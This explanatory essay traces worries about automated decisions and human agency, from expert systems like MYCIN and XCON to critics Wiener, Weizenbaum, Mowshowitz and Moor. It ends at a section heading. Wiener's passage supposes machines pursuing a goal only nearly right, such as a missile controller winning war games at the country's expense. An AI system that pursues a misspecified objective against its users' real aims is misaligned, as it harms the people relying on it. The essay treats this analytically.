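# Automated decisions and the loss of human agency, from expert systems to AI agents

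## What is human agency, and how did an expert system reach a decision?

Automated decision-making is the use of machines to make, or help make, decisions that people would otherwise make themselves. Banks use it to judge loan applications, hospitals to identify patients at risk, and governments to calculate benefits and taxes. For more than sixty years, critics have argued that people lose something, usually called agency, when they hand decisions over to machines, even when the machines decide well.

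Expert systems were the first artificial intelligence programs with which anyone could test that argument at work. An expert system applies rules taken from human specialists to the facts of a case and returns a conclusion or a recommendation. From the 1970s to the 1990s, programmers built them for clinics, factories and government offices. A person normally had to decide what to do with the program's output. Many current AI systems also act on their output by sending messages, placing orders or changing files. The older programs are still worth understanding, partly because a reader can follow one of their decisions by hand from start to finish.

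### Agency and its neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in the most general sense, as any being with the capacity to act. Even ants building a nest count as agents in this sense, though a fire does not. A tradition that the entry traces back at least to Plato and Aristotle distinguishes intentional actions, such as making a phone call or protesting an injustice, and treats them as reason put into practice. Worries about automation concern this more demanding kind of agency.

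Human agency is the capacity of people to set their own goals, choose between options for reasons they can assess, act on the choice and answer for it. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. If a surgeon offers a patient two operations without explaining how they differ, the patient has no reason to choose one over the other. A clerk may see that an application deserves approval but be unable to approve it because the screen has no button for doing so.

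Autonomy is a broader idea than agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by motives that are one's own, rather than the product of manipulation. A woman who thinks it over and lets a fund manager invest her pension has acted autonomously, but she has given up agency over which shares the manager buys. Conversely, a gambler whose weaknesses an app has exploited for months still has agency, because he picks and places every bet, but his motive is hardly his own.

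Authority is the right to make a decision, and control is the power to change or stop what happens. A minister may have the right to halt a benefits program but no practical way to do so before the next payment run, while the technician on night duty can halt it but has no right to.

Responsibility is the most ambiguous of these words, and arguments about computers often shift from one sense of it to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* uses four senses distinguished by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. If a nurse gives a wrong injection, role-responsibility covers the duties of the nurse's post, and causal responsibility links the injection to the harm. Liability concerns who is legally at fault and who pays. Capacity-responsibility is the ability to understand what the rules of conduct require, reason about it and control one's behaviour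 accordingly. Only this last sense comes close to agency. A person can lose agency and still have the other three kinds of responsibility. A nurse who injects whatever dose a pump displays, with no way of checking it, still has the duties of the post and may still be sued.

Delegation means handing all or part of a decision to another person or to a machine. People can delegate without losing agency, and they often do it to get more of what they want. A traveller who lets a route planner pick the roads, for example, has still chosen the destination. People start to lose agency when they can no longer tell how the delegated decisions are going or take them back.

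### The loan officer's signature

The question "Who decided?" rarely has one answer, because a decision has several stages: gathering facts, generating options, choosing one, and carrying out the choice. A machine can take over any of them.

Suppose a baker asks a bank for 20,000 to replace an oven. A loan officer working without software carries out all four stages herself. She reads the accounts and phones the baker about a bad month in spring, considers a full loan, a smaller one or a longer one, picks the smaller one, then signs and releases the money.

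Now the bank automates the gathering of facts. A program fetches the baker's credit record and shows three missed payments, but not that the baker was in hospital at the time, because it has no field for that. The officer chooses as freely as before, but she relies on facts that somebody else selected. Next the bank automates the options. The screen offers only approval at a fixed rate or refusal. Nobody has forbidden the smaller loan, which was the officer's best idea, but it is no longer an option. Then the bank automates the choice. The screen shows a score and the word "refuse", and the officer may override it if she writes a justification, which she has time to do for perhaps two of the forty files on her desk. Last, the bank automates carrying out the decision. Refusals go out at midnight unless the officer stops them.

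She signs in every version, so she keeps her formal authority, which is the right to make the final decision. But her actual influence, which is how far her own judgment shapes the outcome, shrinks at each step. By the end, she has only a veto that she seldom has time to use.

Writers on computer ethics distinguish closed-loop systems, which make a decision and act on it, from open-loop systems, which recommend an action that a person can accept or reject. One popular remedy for the loss of agency is to prefer open-loop designs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn proposed this in 1992 because such designs help keep users active as decision-makers. They do help, but the distinction concerns only the last stage. The bank's system is open-loop until the midnight letters start, and by then the officer has already lost control of the facts, the options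 and most of the choice.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, can further reduce the officer's influence. For example, she might sign a refusal even though the baker's bank statements, open on her desk, contradict the income figure on the screen.

An automated system may affect the agency of three groups. The first two are its users, such as the officer, and the people it decides about, such as the baker. The baker's agency depends on whether the letter gives a reason, whether anyone will listen to the story about the hospital, and whether another bank would judge the case differently. The officer may never think of these things. The third group is society as a whole. If every bank in a country buys the same scoring program, the program's supplier decides what counts as a good borrower. A parliament that wants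 to change that definition may then find that nobody in the country knows how to lend without the program.

A change that helps one of these groups can harm another. A program that answers at once on a Sunday night may give the baker more options but leave the officer with nothing to do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about AI risks of all kinds. The experts judged users and affected people the most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks on developers and governments.

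### What was inside an expert system

*The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982) described expert systems as programs that solve substantial problems generally considered difficult enough to require expertise. The psychologist Flemming Vestergaard pointed out that defining them by task alone is too broad, because it would include the computer guide on an amateur astronomer's telescope. In *Expert Systems! Who Knows?* (1988), Vestergaard preferred to define the programs by how they work, and gave an example of a rule: if there is no coffee, and someone wants coffee, then get some coffee.

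The knowledge base consists of such rules and the facts they apply to. A separate part, the inference engine, compares the rules with the facts and applies the ones that match. Applying a rule may add a new fact, which may make another rule match, and this repeats until the system reaches a conclusion. The separation was the selling point because a specialist could add or correct a rule about coffee, or about bacteria, without changing the program that did the reasoning.

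The best-documented example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. It never went into routine clinical use, but it set the pattern for many later systems. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a history by the system's builders, describes the original plan for a program that would check the antibiotic prescriptions doctors had already written and warn them about bad ones. The team then realised that such a monitor would need an expert's knowledge anyway, and that it would have to draw data from three separate computers, which was hard. They instead built a program that questioned the doctor at a terminal and gave its own advice. The difficulty of linking three computers was therefore part of the reason the machine, rather than the doctor, proposed a treatment first, and that order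 matters a great deal for the user's agency.

MYCIN reasoned mostly by backward chaining. The engine began with a goal, such as identifying an organism, and looked for rules whose conclusions bore on that goal. It then treated the conditions of those rules as new goals. When no rule could settle a condition, it prompted the physician for the answer.

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues print Rule 009, which has two conditions. The organism must be Gram-negative, a result of a standard laboratory stain, and it must be a coccus, meaning that it is round. If both hold, the rule's conclusion is that there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism is *Neisseria*, the genus that includes a common cause of meningitis.

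The engine's goal is to identify the organism, so it searches the rules for determining identity and finds Rule 009. The rule's first condition concerns the stain, so the engine asks the doctor for the result. If the doctor types that the organism is Gram-negative, the condition holds and the engine checks the shape. If the shape is round, the engine records *Neisseria* with a certainty factor of 0.8. It then continues through the remaining rules, because others might also support *Neisseria* or support a different organism.

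Judged by the four stages of the loan officer's decision, this is already a fair amount of automation. The program determined which facts to request and in what order, produced the candidate organisms, and weighed them. The physician supplied the observations and then wrote the prescription, which could differ from the one the program recommended.

Some of those observations were actually judgments. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, written by MYCIN's builders, acknowledges that one question asked whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate". The rules relied on the doctor using the program and the expert who wrote the rule meaning the same thing by that word, but the program could not guarantee that they did.

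### What 0.8 meant

The specialists who supplied the rules told the programmers that one finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it, rather than stating it as certain. The team turned this into a number called the certainty factor. *Details of the Consultation System* specifies that it runs from −1 to +1. Positive numbers count for a conclusion and negative ones against it.

When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors X and Y, the program combines them as X + Y × (1 − X). Take one rule at 0.6 and another at 0.4:

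0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.6 + 0.16 = 0.76

The 0.6 rule covers six tenths of the distance to full certainty, and the 0.4 rule covers four tenths of what is left, which brings the total to 0.76. Applying the rules in the other order gives the same result, 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76, and partial evidence can never push the total past 1. The builders conceded that the total approaches 1 too quickly for some subjects. Ten rules at 0.3 each, for example, produce 0.97.

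If the facts behind a rule were uncertain, the program multiplied the certainty of the weakest required condition by the rule's own factor, so a condition held at 0.5 and a rule of 0.8 yielded 0.4. When the program checked whether a condition held, it ignored any certainty at or below 0.2. Two pieces of evidence at 0.1 combined to 0.19, so the program treated the condition as unknown until a third piece raised the total to 0.27. The builders had added this cutoff mainly to avoid asking pointless questions.

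They had more trouble with conflicting evidence. The early version of the program subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total evidence for it. Eight or nine rules in favour might bring the total to 0.999. A single contrary rule at 0.8 then left 0.199, just under the cutoff, and the program discarded a conclusion that nearly all the evidence supported. Around 1977 the team changed the formula to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals. The same evidence now gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or 0.995. A doctor reading the advice before and after the change would have had no reason to suspect that the program's medical knowledge was the same and only the formula had changed.

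The 0.76 is a certainty factor, which measures how much the evidence changes belief in a hypothesis. It does not mean a 76 percent chance, because a probability measures the belief that results from that change. For example, a test result that lowers a hypothesis's probability from 50 to 40 percent is evidence against it, whereas a certainty factor of 0.4 always means that the evidence supports the hypothesis. The two numbers are close only when the hypothesis was very unlikely to begin with. This is roughly true for any one organism among many, which helps explain why people confused them.

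The factor also included considerations that don't belong in a probability. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, it could express the rule author's doubts about the rule itself and how bad it would be to overlook the disease. For a burned patient, one rule suggested treating for *Pseudomonas* and left out several other organisms that can infect burns, because *Pseudomonas* often kills and resists most common antibiotics. This policy is sensible, but it is also a value judgment about which mistakes to fear most, and on the screen it looked the same as a statement about how often the germ occurs.

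In February 1976, Jan Aikins, a member of the project, raised the question of whose judgment the numbers represented in a message to colleagues. A Stanford professor of infectious diseases had told her that even if the experts at Stanford agreed on the right numbers, experts on the East Coast probably would not. She added that the more exactly the team defined the numbers, the more disagreement it would invite.

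In practice the exact numbers mattered less than this suggests. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases, rounding every factor in the rules to coarser and coarser scales. With only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended treatment in none. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. The treatment probably changed less often mainly because one drug works against many organisms. A physician therefore had little reason to argue over whether a factor should be 0.7 or 0.8. There was more reason to argue over how the rules weighed one danger against another, as in the burns rule, but that weighting was hidden and much harder to see.

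### Asking the program why

MYCIN's builders expected physicians to distrust advice they could not examine, so they let the user interrupt the consultation. The instructions in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* list several commands the user could enter at any question, including RULE, which showed the rule that had generated the question, and WHY, which gave a fuller explanation.

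Scott and colleagues reproduce one such exchange, in which the physician types WHY in response to a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The program first displays its interpretation of the command, then its current goal, which is to determine the category of the organism. It lists the facts already established: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can live with or without oxygen. Then it displays the rule. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is evidence with a strength of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria, and evidence with a strength of 0.1 that it is a species of *Pseudomonas*.

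The physician types WHY again and sees the next goal up, which is to identify the organism; knowing its category helps with that. HOW works in the opposite direction, from a conclusion back to its basis. When the physician asks how the program established that the organism was facultative, it names the rule it used and the rule's weights, 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for an organism that lives without oxygen. When the physician asks how it established the result of the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

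During the consultation the program kept a tree of every goal, with the rules it had tried for each and whether they had succeeded. It moved up the tree to answer WHY and down it to answer HOW. The programmers had built all the rules from a library of 60 standard parts, each with an English template, so the program could turn any rule into a readable sentence. Its explanations therefore listed steps it had actually taken, and a doctor could use them to spot an error, such as a mistyped stain result, in seconds.

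But MYCIN's explanations had a limit. Clancey, who had helped build the program, tried to turn its rules into a course for medical students and was surprised by how little the explanations could teach. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason for the rule is that the drug settles in growing bone and can permanently blacken the teeth. The program didn't contain this reason, so a doctor could type WHY until the chain of goals ran out and still not learn it.

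The omission matters because a doctor needs the reason to know when to break the rule. Blackened teeth are acceptable if the child would otherwise die. A physician would know this from medical school and could confidently overrule the program, but someone without that training would see only a prohibition, which the program would explain by citing a rule.

Clancey found a similar gap in the order of the questions. A physician could not find out why the program looked into one possibility before another. Often there was no reason, because the engine tried the rules for a goal in the order in which someone had entered them. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not do so either. The facility therefore gave users half of what choosing for reasons requires. It showed how the advice followed from the rules, but users had to rely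 on their own knowledge to judge whether the rules were any good.

### Programs that act

MYCIN's output was text on a terminal, but such a program differs little from one that acts. In a robot, for example, the same coffee rule that Vestergaard describes would start the robot making coffee.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions itself. Today it is usually built on a language model. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as, in practice, a language model with access to tools, such as other software and online services. A person sets the task, clarifies it where necessary and approves the actions that need approval.

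The word "agency" implies less when applied to systems than to people. Miehling and colleagues say a system has "functional agency" only if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. A thermostat doesn't meet all three conditions. A system can meet them without choosing its own goals or being accountable for its actions, because functional agency is only the freedom to choose the means to a goal.

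At the loan officer's bank, an agent assigned to clear the day's applications could request the baker's records, write to ask about the bad month in spring, draft an offer, and transfer the money. The officer might see the file four times, once, or only after the baker complained, depending on which actions the bank required her to approve.

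## Why did early critics of computing fear handing decisions to machines?

The first warnings came before expert systems existed, when one of the most impressive decision-making programs played checkers. One concern was that machines would decide badly. Another was that people would lose something even if machines decided well, a problem that better machines would not solve. The same author often raised both concerns, so it helps to ask whether each argument would still hold if the machine decided well.

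### Machines that finish before anyone understands them

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on a new kind of anti-aircraft cannon. He and his colleagues developed a science of feedback systems from that work, which he named cybernetics (Bynum, *Norbert Wiener's Vision*). In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the comforting belief, common at the time, that nothing could come out of a machine except what somebody had put in, and that people could therefore always step in and change its course.

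Norbert Wiener granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build. But over a limited range of tasks, machines work much faster than people, so someone may work out what a machine was doing only long after it has finished, when criticism is useless. Wiener compared this to a driver whose brakes work but who reacts too late to avoid hitting a wall.

An off switch only helps if the operator knows when to press it. Wiener compared an operator who doesn't know this to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who can't stand up because they get no signal about the position of their body.

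His evidence came from checkers. A simple program scored each possible move using fixed weights for factors like lost pieces and mobility. A learning program also stopped from time to time to review its past games and calculate which weights best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors but no longer had a useful grasp of how it reached its moves. It was still clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy throughout the game.

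Wiener worried about machines pursuing a goal that is only nearly right. A program for controlling missiles would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by making more bottles than anyone will buy. He concluded that when people cannot intervene in time, they should be sure that the machine's purpose is the one they really want.

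Wiener's bottle factory is an odd example of excessive speed, because the owner has six months to notice the problem. He needs a stock count more than he needs to react quickly. Wiener's argument therefore covers two problems with different remedies, missing information and lack of time. A bank can hold refusals made at midnight until somebody has read them, but a missile defence can't wait. A consultation program like MYCIN does nothing until the doctor types something, so the argument from speed hardly applies to it.

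The machines in both examples do their assigned tasks well. So as long as machines' goals differ from those of the people who use them, the danger grows as the machines become more capable. Wiener saw the same difficulty in slavery. The master wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience. If the machine's goal were exactly right, the disaster would not happen, even though people would still be unable to intervene.

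### Programs without authors

MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum became famous in the 1960s for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions. According to *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's warning that people might understand their machines too late, and added that the situation Wiener had foreseen was "now upon us".

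Wiener thought that people would be late to understand their programs, but Weizenbaum thought they might never understand the largest ones. Teams of programmers build such a system over many years, adding whatever makes it work better. By the time anyone uses it, most of the programmers have moved on, and no person or small group can explain how the whole system works. Weizenbaum had in mind the programs that selected targets in Vietnam and the Pentagon's computer war games.

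Weizenbaum argued that when no one understands a program, its decisions rest on rules that nobody knows explicitly. Nobody can safely change those rules either, because a substantial change to the program will very likely break it. Nor can an organisation simply drop the program once enough people depend on it. He gave the example of the operating systems of certain large computers, which no one liked but no one could get rid of.

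Weizenbaum also thought that responsibility had "evaporated". When his father settled an argument by saying "it is written", the young Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its author, work out the author's values and disagree. A program that has grown by patches has no such author, so someone who objects to its output has nobody's reasoning to argue with. Meanwhile, the officials who rely on it still believe that they are making policy.

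Weizenbaum named these military systems without documenting any of them, so his readers had to take it on trust that nobody understood them. But he exempted DENDRAL, which used extensive knowledge of chemistry, and Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, because both rested on explicit theories. Unless there is a programming error, a user who thinks Mathlab's answer is wrong is disagreeing with mathematics they can look up. The problem is therefore the lack of a theory more than the size of the program.

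Two of the critics' objections hold even if one of these patchwork programs decides well and does no harm today. A government that changes its mind about what counts as a legitimate target can't get the program to apply the new definition, and nobody can answer for the result.

Ronni Rosenberg argued in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, that the less people understand a system, the more they have to trust it. In Rosenberg's account, whether a program is comprehensible depends on who is using it and for what. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

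According to Rosenberg, a user who cannot follow how a program reached its output must either redo the computer's work or accept the output uncritically. Redoing the work is usually too expensive. Rosenberg quoted John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, who thought it simple economics that a well-paid employee can't spend a week doing by hand what a computer does in five minutes. There is also social pressure not to check, because people who check up on computers seem behind the times. So users drift from relying on the system to trusting it without grounds.

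Like her supervisor, she thought that a good theory offered a solution. MACSYMA was an enormous program for solving calculus problems, and most of its users knew nothing about how it worked. They could still catch its mistakes because they knew the mathematics. For example, they could check an integral by differentiating it and seeing whether they got the original function.

But users have more than two options. The loan officer could recheck five of her forty files, or compare last year's scores with the list of people who repaid. Neither check requires her to understand the program, and good results would give her reason to trust it. Rosenberg held that even the most thorough testing leaves open whether it is appropriate to rely on a system for a particular use. This is a fair point when conditions change, since a good record from ordinary years is a poor guide to a recession. Still, Rosenberg's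 argument applies mainly to machines that nobody has checked, and it weakens as evidence of a machine's reliability accumulates.

### Tasks that demand wisdom

Weizenbaum's best-known argument, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), is based on a difference between deciding and choosing. A computer can decide, because it can calculate which option follows from its rules, but choosing depends on judgment, which calculation cannot replace. In a passage quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum objected to using the word "judgment" for what a computer does, since its logic allows only one outcome.

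He concluded from this that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as those of a judge or a psychiatrist. He accepted that a computer might reach correct decisions in some cases, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being ...".

Weizenbaum explained why in an exchange with John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who had reviewed the book. McCarthy thought its first main point was that computers can never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied having said so, and quoted his own statement that he saw no way to set a limit on a computer's intelligence. He argued instead that a mind acquires its knowledge through its experience of the world, and that a computer's experience must differ from a human being's. He concluded that however intelligent a computer becomes, its intelligence will always be alien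 to human intelligence in some areas of human life.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum argued most concretely about psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine giving therapy if its patients got better. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what the patient loses. He feared that people treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects. He thought many surgeons already end up seeing everyone, including themselves, this way after years of cutting and sewing.

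This objection would apply even if every patient's symptoms disappeared. It is also a prediction about how patients will come to see themselves, and Weizenbaum supported it only with the comparison to surgeons. His experience with ELIZA adds little support, because users treating the program as a person doesn't show that they thought any less of themselves.

Weizenbaum also gave a milder reason on the page that contains "always and necessarily". He wrote that since nobody yet had a way of making computers wise, people ought not yet to give them tasks that demand wisdom. That reason supports a ban only until somebody builds a wise computer, whereas the stronger version would be permanent. Readers who think a good judge need only reach well-reasoned verdicts have grounds only for the temporary ban. The permanent ban also requires the belief that a judge must share the defendant's kind of life.

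### When the method chooses the goal

The computer scientist Abbe Mowshowitz focused more on the organisations that bought computers than on the machines themselves. His lecture *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment* (1977) compared the automation of decisions with the rise of the factory. Factory owners had broken skilled work into simple steps that a machine could perform, and had replaced craftsmen with less skilled operators. Large organisations were now doing the same to decisions, with middle managers in the craftsmen's position.

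Someone has to fix a decision's goal before it can be automated, and Mowshowitz argued that people then debate methods and stop debating the goal. His main example was welfare. Computers are very good at keeping track of transactions, so officials who use them to reform a welfare system end up controlling fraud and standardising report forms, whatever they had hoped to change. He drew on Ida Hoos's study of a failed attempt in the 1960s to apply systems analysis to welfare in California. The analysts had decided what information the administration needed based on what computers could do, when they should have asked what welfare was for.

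Mowshowitz expected the caseworker to become a "data gathering policeman". He accepted that paperwork might get cheaper and that clients might be more likely to receive the benefits they were entitled to, but he thought agencies would use the time saved to give each caseworker more clients. He had similar fears for medicine, where planners imagined physicians managing less highly trained staff who used diagnostic programs. Hardly anyone was comparing that plan with spending the money on preventing illness. He also believed that judgment, like a motor skill, needs practice, so people who seldom use it may lose it.

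Mowshowitz admitted that the effects on social workers could "only be surmised", and he expected hard data to arrive too late to be of much use. His argument holds even if the computer makes no mistakes. If anything, a flawless fraud detector would narrow the debate about welfare more than a faulty one, since nobody would have a reason to reopen it. The argument also depends little on computers, because Mowshowitz blamed a style of administration that was older than them. An agency could damage its caseworkers' judgment in the same way with paper forms, so removing the machines would leave much of the problem in place.

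### Moor's answer: test the machine

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought that critics and enthusiasts were both trying to settle by argument a question that needed evidence. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) first argued that computers do make decisions. In a narrow sense, deciding means only selecting something, as when a person picks a card during a trick. In a broad sense, it includes finding the options and weighing them against one another. Arthur Samuel's checkers program did all of this. Exploring every possible line of play would have taken it about 10²¹ centuries, so it looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and improved its scoring with practice. The program was not conscious, but people also make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

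Moor also distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide. Many people might be able to make a president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them. Giving a computer the power to decide means giving it control. He thought people who refuse to say that a computer "decides" are likely to underestimate what they are handing over.

Moor thought in 1979 that how well computers decide compared with people was largely an empirical question, and still an open one for most kinds of decision. He therefore rejected the confidence of Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had predicted in 1958 that machines would handle the whole range of human problems in the visible future. He also rejected the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's view, since proved wrong, that significant further progress was extremely unlikely.

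The right kind of evidence for judging a decision maker depends on the decision. Someone who bets on horses can be judged by how often he picks winners, and it hardly matters whether he can explain his choices. Grading by a professor has no such clear standard, so nobody can count the "correct" grades. For decisions like these, Moor proposed looking at the reasons given for each one. He used the example of MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs. Experts disagree about the right drug in some cases, but a physician could ask the program for its reasons, and in a preliminary evaluation the experts found 75 percent of its recommendations acceptable.

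MYCIN was a weaker example than Moor supposed. It could show its rules but not the reasons behind them, so physicians had to judge the rules by what they already knew. When standards are fuzzy, Moor's test therefore works best for people who could have made the decision themselves and need the machine least.

Moor replied to Weizenbaum that an outsider may lack information and still be competent. A doctor from far away may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who grew up there, and a computer that has never had an infection may still be good at choosing antibiotics. He also found the word "bases" in Weizenbaum's argument ambiguous, since it might refer to the machine's internal workings or to the reasons it could offer. Weizenbaum hadn't shown that either must always be unacceptable. Perhaps no computer will ever support its verdicts with detailed precedents and a superb theory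 of justice, but no argument can rule out that possibility in advance.

The same standard applies to people who trust computers too easily. Moor thought "the computer says so" was no reason to accept a decision until someone had rigorously tested the computer's competence. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided to lay off a fifth of the staff, when it had only identified the fifth with the least seniority.

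Moor then considered possible rules for limiting computers. One would bar them from any decision that people want to make themselves. Moor agreed that a computer that told people which shoe to put on first would make their lives worse. But he argued that if a computer's diagnoses would save many lives, doctors' wish to make the diagnoses themselves is not a good enough reason to refuse. Another rule would reserve for people any decisions they make better than computers. Moor replied that some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it justifies a few worse decisions.

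Moor thought there could be a strong moral argument for removing people's ability to override a machine, even though the most attractive rule is that they must always have it. He asked readers to imagine computer-driven cars that kill far fewer people than human drivers do, with the accident rate rising sharply whenever a human takes over.

This example largely meets Wiener's condition, even though it seems to conflict with his view. People agree on the purpose, and a count of accidents shows whether the cars are achieving it. Passengers who can't take the wheel can still vote to take the cars off the road. The example therefore justifies giving up control over individual decisions, but not the power to end the arrangement. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik later examined when people can reasonably transfer authority to a computer.

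Moor argued that people have a continuing duty, even after testing a machine, to ask how it has shown its competence and why, given their values, it should decide instead of a person. His reason was that a computer can cause harm but cannot be sued. He feared that economic pressure would stop people from asking these questions. Rosenberg had a similar concern and saw the cost of checking as the main problem.

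More recently, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argued that a computer's decisions differ in kind from a person's, even if they are no worse morally. Someone harmed by a moral agent can say that the agent wronged them. On this view, a computer cannot be a moral agent unless it is conscious and can feel pleasure and pain, because otherwise it can't grasp the full weight of moral reasons. No record of good decisions could refute this argument, because it doesn't depend on competence. But anyone who wants to ban computer decisions on these grounds has the difficult task of explaining why a patient should accept a worse diagnosis in order to get it from somebody capable of wronging them.

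### The one exception

The only decisions Moor would never give to a computer were what people's basic goals and values should be and which should come first. His examples of basic goals included promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth. People judge other decisions by whether they serve goals like these. By definition there are no further goals by which to judge the basic ones, so nobody could test whether a computer had chosen them competently. People also want computers to serve human ends, and letting a computer replace those ends with its own would defeat that purpose. Moor expected people to lose very little by keeping these decisions, because they rarely change their basic goals.

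Deborah G. Johnson, in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025), argues that people cannot reserve the choice of values for themselves, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined with computer decision-making.

MYCIN's rule for burned patients shows how this can happen, because it contains a hidden judgment about which mistakes to fear most. Moor's exception covers priorities as well as values, so it seems to apply to this rule. He could reply that a human expert ranked the mistakes and the program only applied the ranking.

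That reply works for rules that people write down, but less well for a program that learns its own weights, as the checkers player did. In checkers, all the weights serve one agreed goal, winning. A bank has several goals when it lends, such as making a profit, treating applicants fairly and perhaps keeping local shops open. If a program learns from thousands of old loan files how much of one goal to give up for another, it will apply priorities that nobody at the bank discussed.

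Moor's exception is therefore harder to apply than he expected, because people would have to find the value judgments inside a program and decide them deliberately. A physician could do that for the burns rule by reading it and asking its author a question, but nobody would know where to look in a patchwork program like the ones Weizenbaum described.

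## What happened to people who worked with expert systems?

Moor thought the dispute between critics and enthusiasts needed evidence, and studies of expert systems soon provided some. The early studies mostly tested the programs. In the 1980s psychologists also began to study their users, and found that even a good program could leave its user in a bad position.

### At the hospital, the factory and the card company

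In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues published the best-known test of MYCIN, the Stanford program for choosing antibiotics. They took ten difficult cases of meningitis and collected ten treatment plans for each. One plan was MYCIN's, and one was the treatment the patient had received. The others came from eight people at Stanford, ranging from a medical student to five faculty specialists. Eight outside experts then judged the plans without knowing which came from a computer. They found MYCIN's plan acceptable 65 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for the best specialist and 30 percent for the student.

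Each score was based on 80 judgments (eight experts each judged ten cases), and MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two. With so small a margin, it is safer to say that MYCIN matched the specialists, which was still impressive. But the test was done entirely on paper, so no doctor had to decide whether to trust the program, and no patient received the drugs it recommended.

Physicians did not take up MYCIN afterwards either. Using it meant long sessions of answering questions at a terminal. Physicians kept making the whole decision themselves, from collecting the facts to writing the prescription.

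Each order for one of Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers consisted of about 90 components, and somebody had to check that nothing was missing and work out where everything went. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes how Digital and Carnegie Mellon University began building a program for this job in 1978, after three attempts with ordinary programming methods had failed. The prototype, R1, had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts. After more than 50 person-years of further work, the program had about 3,500 rules and had been renamed XCON.

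By 1986 XCON was configuring more than 97 percent of the orders for VAX-11 machines, a figure people sometimes mistake for its accuracy. It had taken over most of the configuration decisions that employees called technical editors used to make by hand. According to Bobrow and colleagues, the editors became more productive and more satisfied because they could concentrate on the interesting problems. The three researchers were well informed, but they cite no survey of the editors, so this is only their impression. It is believable, though, because few people feel diminished when they no longer have to decide which slot a circuit board goes in, and a wrong configuration soon becomes obvious when the parts don't fit.

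The company gave up more than the editors did. XCON's configurations were more uniform than the editors' had been, so Digital adjusted its factory to suit the program. Specialists also had to keep the rules up to date. Of the roughly 2,500 rules they added after the prototype, almost 40 percent made major refinements to XCON's knowledge and about 35 percent dealt with new types of computer. Bobrow and colleagues thought this upkeep well worth its high cost. Still, a manufacturer that relies on such a program can correct any single configuration but would struggle to go back to doing the job by hand. Weizenbaum had warned about programs that no one understood and no one could stop using, but Digital had a named person responsible for each type of error.

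American Express charge cards had no preset spending limit, so when a purchase looked unusual, an employee known as an authorizer had to decide whether to allow it while the customer waited in the shop. In the late 1980s the company introduced the Authorizer's Assistant, an expert system that collected the customer's records from the company's databases and recommended approving or refusing the charge. Unlike MYCIN users, authorizers didn't have to type in the facts and could start from the recommendation. They still made the final decision, but how much real influence they had depended on how often they had the time and courage to disagree with the system.

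### The user as go-between

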